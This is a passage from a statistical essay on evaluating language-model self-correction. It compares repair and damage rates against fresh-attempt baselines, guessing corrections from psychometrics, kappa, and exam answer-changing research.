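A reasonable default for K is five attempts per item. With 200 items like those in the example, the standard error of F is about 1.6 points with two attempts per item, 0.9 with five and 0.7 with ten. If the evaluator can collect only 1,000 answers, the standard error of F is similar for 500 items answered twice, 200 items answered five times or 100 items answered ten times, but using more items gives a better estimate of accuracy.

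Sorting items by difficulty can take more attempts. A common target is a reliability of 0.8 for each item's average score, which requires about 4(1 − r)/r attempts, where r is the reliability of a single attempt. An item needs seven attempts when r is 0.375 and two when r is 0.75.

The baseline should use the same *temperature* as the experiment. This setting controls how readily a model picks words other than the most probable one. A low temperature tends to push each pᵢ towards 0 or 1, so fewer answers flip. Wang found that on CRUXEval, a test of understanding computer code, variation between answers to the same question outweighed differences between questions at a temperature of 0.8, but not at 0.2. Temperature can also change accuracy. *GYROval* (2026) describes a true/false example in which lowering the temperature from one to zero raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. A baseline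 at temperature zero is therefore of little use for judging a review run at an ordinary temperature.

The wording should stay fixed too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on rephrased questions and found that, in some cases, the answers to more than 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. The control suggested for Li's experiment, a reworded prompt that doesn't ask for a review, would show how many answers flip because of the new wording alone.

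If another model judges the answers, some flips may come from the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports test-retest reliabilities between 0.84 and 0.99 for models used as judges across repeated runs. Having the judge mark the same saved answers twice would show how much of F comes from marking.

### How much current models vary

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran several models 64 times per question on two benchmarks. GAIA tasks may need many steps and several tools, and FRAMES questions require information from several documents. The researchers report the *intraclass correlation*, which here estimates the same quantity as r. The last two columns below show the results of applying the retest formula to their figures for two models with web search.

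| | Accuracy | r | Repair rate from re-answering | Damage rate from re-answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hardest GAIA tasks | 6.6% | 0.304 | 4.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, easiest GAIA tasks | 62.3% | 0.774 | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 16.8% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.496 | 39.0% | 11.4% |

On FRAMES, GPT-5 would appear to correct 39% of its errors and GPT-4o 17%, although neither reviewed its answers. Each model therefore needs its own baseline before anyone compares repair rates. These figures come from only 50 questions, and some of the variation may come from outside the models, because Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts as wrong answers and used another model to grade the answers.

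They recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, partly because their correlations fell as they added runs. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA tasks, the correlation fell from 0.648 with two runs to 0.561 with 64. But their formula counts leftover noise in each question's average as a real difference between questions, and that bias alone would produce a fall from about 0.64 to 0.56. The pair-counting method above does not have this bias, so it can use fewer runs.

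Wang offers a rule of thumb for evaluators who have no repeated runs. On many benchmarks, the spread of question difficulty follows a curve that implies an r of about 0.5, so fresh attempts would correct about A/2 of the errors. This estimate is useful for planning but too rough to replace a measurement. Most of the correlations reported by Mustahsan and colleagues are higher than 0.5, as are Cacioli's for small models, and r can be much lower on multiple-choice sets where the model is close to guessing.

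The newest models vary less on easy tasks but still differ a good deal from one another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, in 136 families of four similar tasks. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to get all four tasks in a family right four times each.

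That drop doesn't measure churn. When given the same prompt four times, the top five models were right every time on 93.8% to 97.5% of prompts. The 86% is lower because one failure in 16 answers fails the whole family, and some of those failures are on prompts the model never gets right. Across all 18 models, these consistent failures account for roughly half of the shortfall.

The share of prompts that get both right and wrong answers in four tries is a better guide to churn. It ranges from 0.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These mixed results are a little under four times as common as flips in one direction, so such flips occur on about 0.1% of prompts for Astra and 8% or 9% for Flash-Lite.

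Models with nearly equal scores can have very different baselines, so churn needs to be measured even when accuracy is high. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single try and GPT-6.2 Sol got 97.3%, but Sol had mixed results on 2.6% of prompts, more than six times Astra's share. By the same calculation, a fresh attempt would repair about one in twenty of Astra's errors and about one in four of Sol's. These repair rates are imprecise because each model failed only about 12 to 15 prompts per run.

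### Variation at temperature zero

A model's answers can change between identical runs even at temperature zero, where it always picks its most probable next word. Qwen3-8B's answers changed this way in the test described earlier.

*GYROval* cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts varied because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the rounding in the model's calculations. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. With software whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

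Such software runs more slowly, and commercial providers don't guarantee identical outputs. Splitting a model across several graphics processors may add variation, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026).

How much this matters seems to depend on the task. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, treats the remaining variation as small and confined to the few items where two options are almost equally likely. But *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that over ten runs of each coding agent, scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at higher settings. This is likely because coding agents write and run programs over many steps, so a small early difference has many chances to grow. Evaluators should therefore measure the flip share at temperature zero too, rather than assume it is zero.

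### When the model can see its first answer

Unlike a fresh attempt, a review is not independent of the first answer. The model has its earlier answer and reasoning in its context and may keep them. Review could then change far fewer answers than a fresh attempt would, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

In the 1,000-item example, suppose the model keeps its first answer on a random four-fifths of the items and answers the rest afresh. We would expect 30 repairs and 30 damages instead of 150 of each. Now suppose a real review produces 80 repairs and 20 damages. It makes four times as many repairs as damages, and its damage rate is 3.3%, compared with 25% for fresh attempts. But its repair rate is only 20%, compared with 37.5% for fresh attempts, so an evaluator who looked only at repair rates would conclude that the review had failed. The evaluator needs to compare both rates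 with the baseline and include a control that changes as many answers as the review did.

Review can also change more answers than a fresh attempt, especially if the prompt argues against the first answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that seven leading models had answered correctly and gave each model a coherent argument for a wrong option. The models changed between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, depending on the model.

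## Correcting the score for lucky guesses

Measuring churn requires running every question several times. Psychometrics has an older method for multiple-choice tests, which estimates the number of lucky answers from the number of wrong ones. This method needs only the four counts from a single revision, but it relies on a strong assumption about guessing.

### The classical correction

Suppose a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly among k options. A blind guess succeeds one time in k, so on average each lucky guess comes with k − 1 unlucky ones. The correction takes off one point for every k − 1 wrong answers:

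corrected score = right answers − wrong answers / (k − 1)

Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the example of someone who gets 25 items right and 12 wrong on a five-option test and leaves 13 blank. Since a blind guess has a one-in-five chance of being right, 12 wrong answers suggest 15 blind guesses, three of them lucky, so the corrected score is 22. If questions have different numbers of options, each wrong answer subtracts 1/(k − 1) of a point, where k is the number of options for that question.

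When a model answers every question, as language models usually do, the correction only rescales the accuracy A to (kA − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of answer options. With four options, 25% becomes zero, 100% stays the same, and every gain or loss grows by a third. The correction therefore cannot turn a gain into a loss or show that a gain came from luck.

Psychometricians have long doubted the correction's assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible", though he defended the correction on other grounds. People often know enough to rule out some options. In another of Frary's examples, someone rules out one wrong option on each of 15 four-option items and guesses among the other three. On average, they get five right and ten wrong, which leaves 1⅔ points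 after the correction.

False beliefs have the opposite effect. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) shows that they always push expected scores below those of complete ignorance.

### Separating learning from luck

Economics teachers often give the same test before and after a course. Walstad and Wagner (2016), in *The disaggregation of value-added test scores to assess learning outcomes*, sort the pairs of answers into four types: *positive learning* (wrong then right), *negative learning* (right then wrong), *retained learning* (right both times) and *zero learning* (wrong both times). A revision has the same four outcomes, with repairs corresponding to positive learning and damages to negative learning.

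Some of this "learning" is luck. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Adjusting for guessing and applying a statistical test*, assume that each student knows the answer throughout, learns it, forgets it or never knows it. Students who don't know the answer guess, with a 1/k chance of success, and their second guess doesn't depend on their first. Smith and Wagner solve a set of simultaneous equations, but we can reach the same estimators in three steps:

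1. Only students who never know the answer can be wrong both times, and the chance of two wrong guesses is ((k − 1)/k)². Dividing the wrong-wrong share by this gives the share who never know.
2. When these students guess wrong the first time, one in k guesses right the second time and the other k − 1 are wrong again. Lucky repairs therefore equal the wrong-wrong share divided by k − 1. Right-then-wrong guesses are equally common, so the same number of damages are due to luck.
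3. The remaining repairs come from students who learned the answer after guessing wrong. Another 1/k of the learners had guessed right the first time, so they appear as right-right. Multiplying by k/(k − 1) adds them back.

In symbols:

true learning = k/(k − 1) × (wrong-right − wrong-wrong/(k − 1))

true forgetting = k/(k − 1) × (right-wrong − wrong-wrong/(k − 1))

In a hypothetical four-option test, 24% of answers change from wrong to right, 12% change from right to wrong, 30% stay right and 34% stay wrong. Lucky guesses account for 34/3, or 11.3 points, of the wrong-to-right changes. Subtracting them leaves 12.7 points, and multiplying by 4/3 gives true learning of 16.9%. For forgetting, subtracting 11.3 from 12 leaves 0.7 points, and multiplying by 4/3 gives 0.9%. This table shows how the four groups would produce the observed answers, as percentages of all items.

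| | Share | Right-right | Wrong-right | Right-wrong | Wrong-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew throughout | 21.8 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned | 16.9 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgot | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Never knew | 60.4 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 34.0 |
| Total | 100 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 34.0 |

Chance accounts for nearly half of the apparent repairs and almost all of the apparent damages. Yet the raw gain of 12 points understates the true gain of 16, because lucky guesses added 19.3 points to the first score and only 15.3 to the second, when there were fewer unknown answers to guess. Guessing can therefore hide an improvement as well as create the appearance of one.

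Smith and Wagner applied their method to 3,255 students who took a national economics test before and after a course. The adjustment lowered average positive learning from 26% to 19% and average negative learning from 15% to 5%. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore probably due to good luck on the first test or bad luck on the second.

The estimates are noisy in small samples. Smith and Wagner also simulated classes in which a fifth of the students knew the answer from the start and nobody learned or forgot anything. With four options, the estimate of true learning still exceeded 19% in one in twenty classes of 30 students. The corresponding figure was 10% for classes of 100 and 6% for classes of 300. The algebra is the same for one model answering many questions, so an estimate of 17% would be good evidence of learning on 100 questions but not on 30.

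### When the guessing rate is unknown

Smith and Wagner's formulas require the chance that someone who doesn't know the answer will guess it correctly. In *Guessing and Forgetting*, Cor and Sood (2016) estimate this chance from the same data with a *latent-class model*, which explains the observed answers by sorting people into unobserved groups. They assume that nobody forgets an answer over a short period, so the groups are people who know the answer both times, people who learn it and people who guess both times.

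In *Model Validation*, a guide to their software, Sood and Cor derive the probability of each outcome. If nobody forgets, every right-wrong pair comes from someone who guessed both times. The guessing rate is then the right-wrong share divided by the combined right-wrong and wrong-wrong shares, which in the example is 12/46, or 26%. True learning is the raw gain divided by one minus the guessing rate, or 16.2%.

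Cor and Sood applied the model to Deliberative Polls, which survey people before and after they discuss public issues. Adjusting for guessing raised the estimates of learning by about 13% and removed an apparent gap in learning between men and women.

Their assumption is reasonable for people at a discussion event, but not for an AI model under pressure to change its answer. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answers, it corrected 32 wrong answers and changed 149 right answers to wrong ones. The latent-class formulas would give a guessing rate of 36% on questions with five options, and true learning of −15%. The error would be harder to spot in a less extreme case. With one set of four counts, the latent-class model has as many unknowns as independent data points, so it fits any net gain perfectly even if its assumptions are wrong.

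*On Guessing* (Smith and White, 2021) examines what happens when the assumed guessing rate is wrong. The next table shows the four-option example adjusted with different rates. A rate of 33% would be right if test-takers could always rule out one wrong option.

| Assumed guessing rate | Lucky repairs | True learning | True forgetting | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 22.5% | 9.1% | 13.3 points |
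| 20% | 8.5% | 19.4% | 4.4% | 15.0 points |
| 25% | 11.3% | 16.9% | 0.9% | 16.0 points |
| 33% | 17.0% | 10.5% | −7.5% | 18.0 points |

The estimate of learning falls by more than half from the top row to the bottom, while the estimated gain changes much less. Forgetting can't be negative, so a negative estimate suggests that the assumed guessing rate is too high. On one question in the national economics test, Smith and Wagner's estimated guessing rate of 29% produced a forgetting estimate of −13%. A rate of 19%, still within the margin of error, produced −3%.

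If the guessing rate may be far from 1/k, Smith and White suggest setting true forgetting to zero and solving for the guessing rate. In the example, this gives the same 26% and 16.2% as the latent-class formulas. They defend the assumption with experience from many courses, where estimated forgetting was nearly always below 5%. Evaluators of language models have no such record, and damage is part of what they want to measure.

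Smith and White also divide true learning by the share of answers that students did not know at the start. In revision experiments, this gives a repair rate adjusted for guessing. In the example, the raw repair rate is 24/58, or 41%, and the adjusted rate is 16.9/77.3, or 22%.

### Cohen's kappa

With two possible answers, blind guessing should score 50%. But if 90% of the correct answers are "yes", a model can score 90% by always saying yes. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this by comparing the observed agreement between two sets of ratings with the agreement expected if they were unrelated:

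kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than expected by chance. To find the expected agreement, we multiply the two raters' rates of using each answer, then add the products. If the correct answers on a multiple-choice test are spread evenly over the k options, the expected agreement is 1/k and kappa equals the classical corrected score divided by the number of items.

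*LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) illustrates why scores need correcting for lucky guesses. The researchers had GPT-5-mini judge whether individual steps in maths solutions were sound. The model was too strict, so they told it how its ratings differed from experts' and had it grade again. The feedback came from expert labels, so this is not intrinsic self-correction. On 1,000 test steps, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. However, experts had marked 916 of the steps as sound, so calling every step sound would have scored 91.6%.

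The reported accuracies and error counts let us rebuild both tables:

| | Rated sound before | Rated unsound before | Rated sound after | Rated unsound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound according to experts | 772 | 144 | 840 | 76 |
| Unsound according to experts | 66 | 18 | 67 | 17 |
| All steps | 838 | 162 | 907 | 93 |

Before the feedback, the model rated 83.8% of steps sound and the experts rated 91.6% sound. If the two sets of ratings were unrelated, they would agree on 0.838 × 0.916 + 0.162 × 0.084 of the steps, or 78.1%. They actually agreed on 79.0%, so kappa was (79.0 − 78.1)/(100 − 78.1), or 0.04. After the feedback, the agreement expected by chance was 83.9% and kappa was 0.11.

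Murugaboopathy and colleagues also tried changing the original ratings at random, without reading the steps, until about the right share of each type of step was rated sound.

| | Accuracy | Unsound steps caught, out of 84 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 79.0% | 18 | 0.04 |
| After feedback and regrading | 85.7% | 17 | 0.11 |
| Random changes, average of 20 draws | 86.7% | 5 or 6 | 0.01 |
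| Every step rated sound | 91.6% | 0 | 0 |

Random changes raised accuracy more than regrading did, but they discarded most of the correct detections. Regrading kept nearly all of them and halved the false alarms. Even so, a kappa of 0.11 is poor, and the model still missed four out of five unsound steps.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues conclude that the feedback made the model less strict but no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. On a subset with 84 steps of each kind, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. But that subset happened to include few false alarms, which left less room to improve. The initial accuracy implies six false alarms among the sound steps, while the rate in the full set would predict about 13. On all 1,000 steps, the average of the model's accuracies on sound and unsound steps rose from 52.9% to 56.0%.

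This small improvement in discrimination did not carry over to steps from other problems, where feedback raised accuracy from 78.0% to 83.3% but lowered the F1 score for unsound steps from 0.120 to 0.067. F1 combines the share of unsound steps caught with the share of flagged steps that are actually unsound. Telling the model only that it was too strict overall worked about as well as the detailed feedback. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from reduced strictness.

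### Problems with kappa

Kappa depends on how common each correct answer is, even when the checker's ability stays the same. Suppose a checker catches 80% of unsound steps and passes 90% of sound ones. Its kappa is 0.70 if half the steps are unsound, 0.50 if 8.4% are, and 0.21 if 2% are. Kappa is therefore a poor way to compare results from benchmarks with different shares of errors.

In the extreme case where every step in a set is sound, kappa carries no information. It is zero for any checker that flags at least one step and undefined for one that flags none. LUCID feedback raised accuracy on one set of web tasks from 10.8% to 97.4%, and these figures are what we would expect if every step in that set were sound. If so, the 86.6-point gain shows only that the model stopped rejecting nearly every step.

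Kappa can also change when a checker becomes more or less strict without getting better at finding errors. An evaluator should therefore report kappa together with the share of unsound steps the checker caught and the share of sound steps it wrongly flagged.

Another objection is that kappa's expected agreement treats all ratings as possible guesses. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a model in which raters guess only occasionally, on hard cases. When there are two possible answers, *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* estimates the share of cases with guessing as twice the share with disagreement. For the LUCID steps, this puts guessing at 42% before feedback and 29% after. But the estimate is only 17% for a checker that calls every step sound, so ranking checkers by it would put this useless checker above the real one.

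### Where the corrections fail for language models

The adjusted estimators assume that when a model doesn't know an answer, it guesses at random, independently of any earlier guess. Language models violate this assumption in several ways, which can make the estimates too high or too low.

Models choose some wrong options more often than others. When a tempting wrong option pulls the score below 1/k, the correction makes a false gain larger. In the hard set from the first section, random switching raised accuracy from 10% to 16% on four-option questions. The formulas turn this 6-point rise into a true gain of 8 points, with learning at −24% and forgetting at −32%. Neither can really be negative, so the evaluator can at least tell that the assumptions have failed.

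Models also tend to repeat the same wrong answer, especially when they can see it. With Liu and colleagues' neutral review prompt, GPT-3.5 answered about 280 of the 1,221 five-option questions wrong both times. Blind guessing would imply about 70 lucky repairs, but the model made only 12 repairs in total, so subtracting 70 would leave a negative number. Some of the 12 might be real corrections, but this method cannot identify them.

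Partial knowledge has the opposite effect. In the 1,000-item churn example, two fresh attempts should produce 150 repairs, 150 damages and 250 items that are wrong both times. If the items have four options, the formulas count only 83 of the repairs as luck. They give estimates of 8.9% of the answers learned and another 8.9% forgotten, although the model only answered the same questions twice.

An evaluator can test for these problems by applying the formulas to two fresh attempts with no review. If the estimate of either true learning or true forgetting is not close to zero, the correction is unsuitable for that model and question set. Passing this test does not fully validate the correction for reviews, because the model sees its first answer during a review but not during a fresh attempt.

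### Open-ended questions

A correction for guessing changes little on open-ended questions, where blind guesses almost never succeed. *Using guess*, another guide to Cor and Sood's software, says that guessing is not a serious issue on such questions. Exceptions include questions with few plausible answers, such as how many real roots a cubic equation has.

But even without blind guesses, churn can cause repairs. If the 1,000 items in the churn example were open-ended, fresh attempts would still produce 150 repairs, and a correction for guessing would not subtract any of them.

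In the first section's table, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 381 answers on open-ended maths problems and got 708 wrong both times. Even if a blind guess had a one in 100 chance of being right, only about seven of those repairs would be due to luck. Solving the problems again from scratch might produce far more repairs than that.

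## Reading the counts of repaired and damaged answers

Exam researchers have counted repaired and damaged answers since the 1920s to find out whether students gain by changing their answers. Their counts look much more favourable than most of those from language models. The exam counts also led to a dispute about what such counts can prove.

### Students who change their answers

Students often hear that they should stick with their first answer. *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review* (Procop, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 87 directors of pathology training programmes. Of these, 80 had heard this advice and only 23 rejected it.

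The evidence is against the advice. A 1984 review by Benjamin and colleagues covered 33 studies, and according to *Multiple-Choice Tests*, a popular summary, people did not lower their scores by changing answers in any of them. Procop and colleagues also cite a 1994 meta-analysis, which pooled 75 studies. The table sets its figures beside three later sets of data:

- Papanastasiou (2015), in *Psychometric changes on item difficulty due to item review by examinees*, had 1,062 students circle answers in pen on five-option tests, so that any change left a crossed-out answer behind.
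- Ouyang, Harik and colleagues, in *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, used computer logs from 27,830 people taking a medical licensing exam.
- *Beyond the Bubble* reports 46 revised answers out of 840.

| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong | Share of changed wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 pooled studies | 57% | 21% | 22% | 72% |
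| Five-option tests | 42% | 17% | 41% | 51% |
| Medical licensing exam | 42% | 29% | 27% | 61% |
| 46 revised answers | 50% | 17% | 33% | 61% |

(The pooled wrong-to-wrong figure is what the other two leave over. On the licensing exam, another 2% of changes went from right to wrong and back again.)

Papanastasiou's students did better than random guessing when they changed their answers. Someone who abandons a wrong answer on a five-option test and picks another option at random will be right 25% of the time, but the students were right 51% of the time. They also repaired far more answers than they damaged, whereas answering again from scratch would repair and damage about the same number.

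Students also have advantages that a model reviewing its own answer lacks. They can correct slips of the pen, pick up clues from later questions and, most importantly, choose which answers to change. In one block of about 44 questions, the licensing candidates went back to 16 on average and left 14.6 unchanged. They repaired 0.59 answers and damaged 0.40, a gain of about 0.4 percentage points. In a typical self-correction experiment, the model has to review every answer, including those it would never have chosen to revisit.

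### The dispute of 2011

Van der Linden, Jeon and Ferrara challenged the usual reading of the counts in *A Paradox in the Study of the Benefits of Test-Item Review* (2011). According to Kim's *Partial Identification of Answer Reviewing Effects in Multiple-Choice Exams* (2019), they objected that the counts don't account for ability, which may affect both the changes people make and their final scores. They used item response theory, which models the chance of a right answer from the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and found "substantial losses due to changing initial responses for all ability levels".

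In 2012 the same journal printed an erratum acknowledging that the analysis was flawed. The same issue carried a reply by Bridgeman (2012), *A Simple Answer to a Simple Question on Changing Answers*. According to Ouyang and colleagues, Bridgeman reanalysed the data and found that 76% of examinees had improved their scores by changing answers.

The erratum removed the finding of losses but left the objection about ability unanswered. Ouyang and colleagues partly answer it by splitting their candidates by total score. Those who failed the exam repaired 1.28 answers for every one they damaged, those in the middle 1.44 and the strongest 1.58. The benefit therefore grows with ability, but repairs outnumber damages in all three groups, so mixing strong and weak candidates doesn't explain the pattern in the pooled counts.

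### Changing an answer and reviewing it

Kim separated two questions that the literature had treated as one, whether people gain by *changing* an answer and whether they gain by *reviewing* it, which may not lead to a change. Only reviewing makes sense as a policy, since an examiner can let people look at their answers again but can hardly order them to pick different ones.

In earlier work, Kim found that changing answers helped the people who changed them and would have hurt those who kept them. The harm would come from changing answers that were already right. If 80 of 100 kept answers are right, for example, changing all of them would lose 80 marks and gain at most 20. So the benefit for answers people chose to change is no reason to change the others.

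Kim defines the effect of reviewing an answer by comparing two *potential outcomes*: whether the final answer would be right with a review, and whether it would be right without one. The outcome without a review is always known, because the first answer would stand. The outcome with a review is known only if the review took place. An answer sheet often doesn't show whether it did, because the student may have checked an unchanged answer and kept it, or never looked at it again.

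This gives eight groups:

| First and final answer | Reviewed? | With a review | Without a review | Effect of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | No | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong | No | Right | Wrong | +1 (missed repair) |
| Wrong, wrong | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong, right | Yes | Right | Wrong | +1 (repair) |
| Right, wrong | Yes | Wrong | Right | −1 (damage) |
| Right, right | No | Wrong | Right | −1 (avoided damage) |
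| Right, right | No | Right | Right | 0 |
| Right, right | Yes | Right | Right | 0 |

For the answers that people did review, the average effect is

(repairs − damages) / number of answers reviewed

The sheet gives the numerator but not the denominator, which is the number of questions reviewed, so it shows whether reviewing helped these answers but not by how much. Logs can supply the denominator. If each revisit on the licensing exam counts as a review, the effect is 0.19/16, or 1.2 percentage points per question reviewed.

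The average effect over all answers also includes the missed repairs and the avoided damages, which nobody can observe. Kim puts limits on it by taking the extreme cases. At worst, every right answer that stayed right would have become wrong under review. At best, review would have fixed every wrong answer that stayed wrong, apart from those the student had changed to another wrong option, since the student must already have reviewed them. With everything as a share of all answers, the limits are

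lowest effect = repairs − damages − right-right

highest effect = repairs − damages + wrong-wrong − wrong answers changed to other wrong answers

First accuracy counts both the answers that were later damaged and those that stayed right, so the lowest possible effect of reviewing every answer is the share repaired minus first accuracy. On the first of Papanastasiou's tests, students first got 52.3% of answers right. They repaired 3.2% of all answers, damaged 1.3% and swapped one wrong option for another on about 2.3%. The effect of reviewing every answer could therefore be anywhere from a loss of 49 percentage points to a gain of 44.

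Kim had the same problem with a statewide maths test taken by 71,902 fourth-graders. Repairs outnumbered damages on 52 of the 53 questions, so reviewing helped the pupils who did it on nearly every question. But the limits on the effect for all pupils included zero on every question. If missed repairs are more common than avoided damages, as Kim assumes, reviewing would help pupils as a whole on those 52 questions. That assumption is reasonable for pupils who are trying to do well, but it can't be tested using the answer sheets.

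On the remaining question (number 38), 595 pupils changed from wrong to right and 1,238 from right to wrong. Kim had no access to the question's wording. The cause could be a wrong option that looks better on a second reading, or a mistake in the answer key. Totals across all 53 questions would have hidden this result, which is a good reason to publish counts for each question.

Kim compares reviewing an answer with leaving it alone, so a lucky switch counts as a benefit of reviewing just as a discovered mistake does. Even a precise estimate of Kim's effect would therefore not measure self-correction. On the hard set from the first section, for example, a review prompt that made a model switch answers at random would cause a six-point gain.

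### What is easier with models

Most of Kim's difficulties disappear when the test-taker is a language model. The evaluator can have the model review every answer, so there are no missed repairs or avoided damages to guess at, and the average effect of the review equals the net gain.

Assigning reviews at random also isolates the effect of reviewing better with models than with people. Papanastasiou describes a 1992 experiment in which people who could review their answers scored higher than an equivalent group who could not. The first group knew from the start that they could go back, and feeling more at ease may explain some of the difference. A model gives the same kind of first answer whether or not a review follows, as long as nothing in its prompt has mentioned one. If the first prompt does announce a review, the model may answer differently, so the evaluator should use the same announcement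 in the control.

Two of Kim's problems can return in a new form. The first is that an unchanged answer may not reflect a judgement. In one of Zhang's runs, Olmo-3-7B answered 533 of 1,319 maths problems correctly both before and after review, with no repairs and no damages. The review prompt asked the model to say whether it was keeping or changing its answer. The logs show that the model explicitly chose to keep 869 answers and that the software kept another 432 by default. Without those logs, a reader might conclude that the model had checked and approved every answer.

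The other problem is that the four counts miss corrections made before the first answer. Kim leaves out any thinking a student does before marking a first answer, and models that reason at length may likewise check their work several times before giving one. A low repair rate therefore doesn't show that such a model seldom corrects itself.

### How the balance depends on first accuracy

Zhang's full study covers 29 models in 82 combinations of model and task. A single review lowered accuracy in 39 of these combinations: 20 of 28 on the yes/no questions, 10 of 28 on maths and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

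We can rearrange the first section's formula for net gain as

net gain = (repair rate + damage rate) × (break-even accuracy − first accuracy)

where

break-even accuracy = repair rate / (repair rate + damage rate)

A model that starts below its break-even accuracy gains from review and one that starts above it loses. Here are the results for the six cases in which Zhang gives all four counts as examples:

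| | First accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.7% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, maths | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, yes/no | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92.3% | +11.2 |
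| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, causal | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 88.6% | +7.3 |

On the yes/no questions, Olmo repaired a much smaller share of its errors than Llama-3.1-70B did, yet Olmo's accuracy rose while Llama's fell. When accuracy is near 90%, a model has about nine right answers for every wrong one, so the damage rate affects accuracy far more than the repair rate does.

The break-even accuracy describes one model on one set of questions. Rates from an easy set do not reliably predict the result on a hard one, because the rates will change. Fresh attempts show this most clearly. By the retest formula, their break-even accuracy always equals the model's first accuracy, so it changes whenever that accuracy does, and answering again has no expected gain.

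Net gain also gives repairs and damages equal weight, but users may not weigh them equally. Zhang weights damages separately to allow for this. Llama-3.1-8B made 381 repairs and 44 damages on maths, so its review is worthwhile unless a damage matters at least 8.7 times as much as a repair. Olmo made 96 repairs and 40 damages on the yes/no questions, which puts the limit at 2.4.

Since many reviews did harm, Zhang also trained *gates*, which are small classifiers that look at a first answer and decide whether the model should revise it. They use features such as the model's confidence and the format of the answer. Results varied widely:

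| | First answers | Revise everything | Revise when the gate allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, yes/no | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate turned a large loss into a gain for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that first answers contain some information about which revisions will help. But the gate was trained with answer keys to use that information, so its success is not evidence that the model can find its own errors. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records do not always confirm that a gate was trained and tested on different questions.

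### Repairs from a change of preference

The two causal-reasoning results in the table of break-even accuracies can be explained without any error-finding, although they look like strong evidence of self-correction. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B repaired 301 answers and damaged only 50, a ratio of six to one. Neither a fresh attempt nor random switching between two options would produce that ratio at that accuracy.

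In Zhang's results for Corr2Cause, three models start at exactly 84.77% accuracy, and two of them also finish there. The most likely reason is that each gave the same answer, presumably "no", to every question. If so, "no" is correct for 1,904 of the 2,246 questions and "yes" for the other 342.

Suppose a model's "yes" answers have nothing to do with the truth, and the review only makes it say "yes" less often. Each switch from "yes" to "no" then has an 84.77% chance of repairing an answer and a 15.23% chance of damaging one. The next table compares the observed counts with what the same number of switches would produce by chance.

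| | Observed repairs and damages | Expected from blind switches to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 301, 50 | 298, 53 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 213, 49 | 222, 40 |

The match is close, and the same explanation fits the study's largest gain. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, still about one percentage point below the score it would get by answering "no" every time.

Zhang does not report which way the answers moved, so these results don't prove that the models merely changed their preference. An evaluator who has the answers can check by counting repairs and damages separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and questions whose correct answer is "no". A growing preference for "no" can only repair answers to the "no" questions and damage answers to the "yes" questions, while a model that finds its errors should make repairs in both groups. The same check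 works for multiple-choice tests if some option letters are correct more often than others.

### Repeated rounds

When a model reviews its answer over repeated rounds, its accuracy tends to plateau at the level Yang and colleagues predict, which a little algebra can explain.

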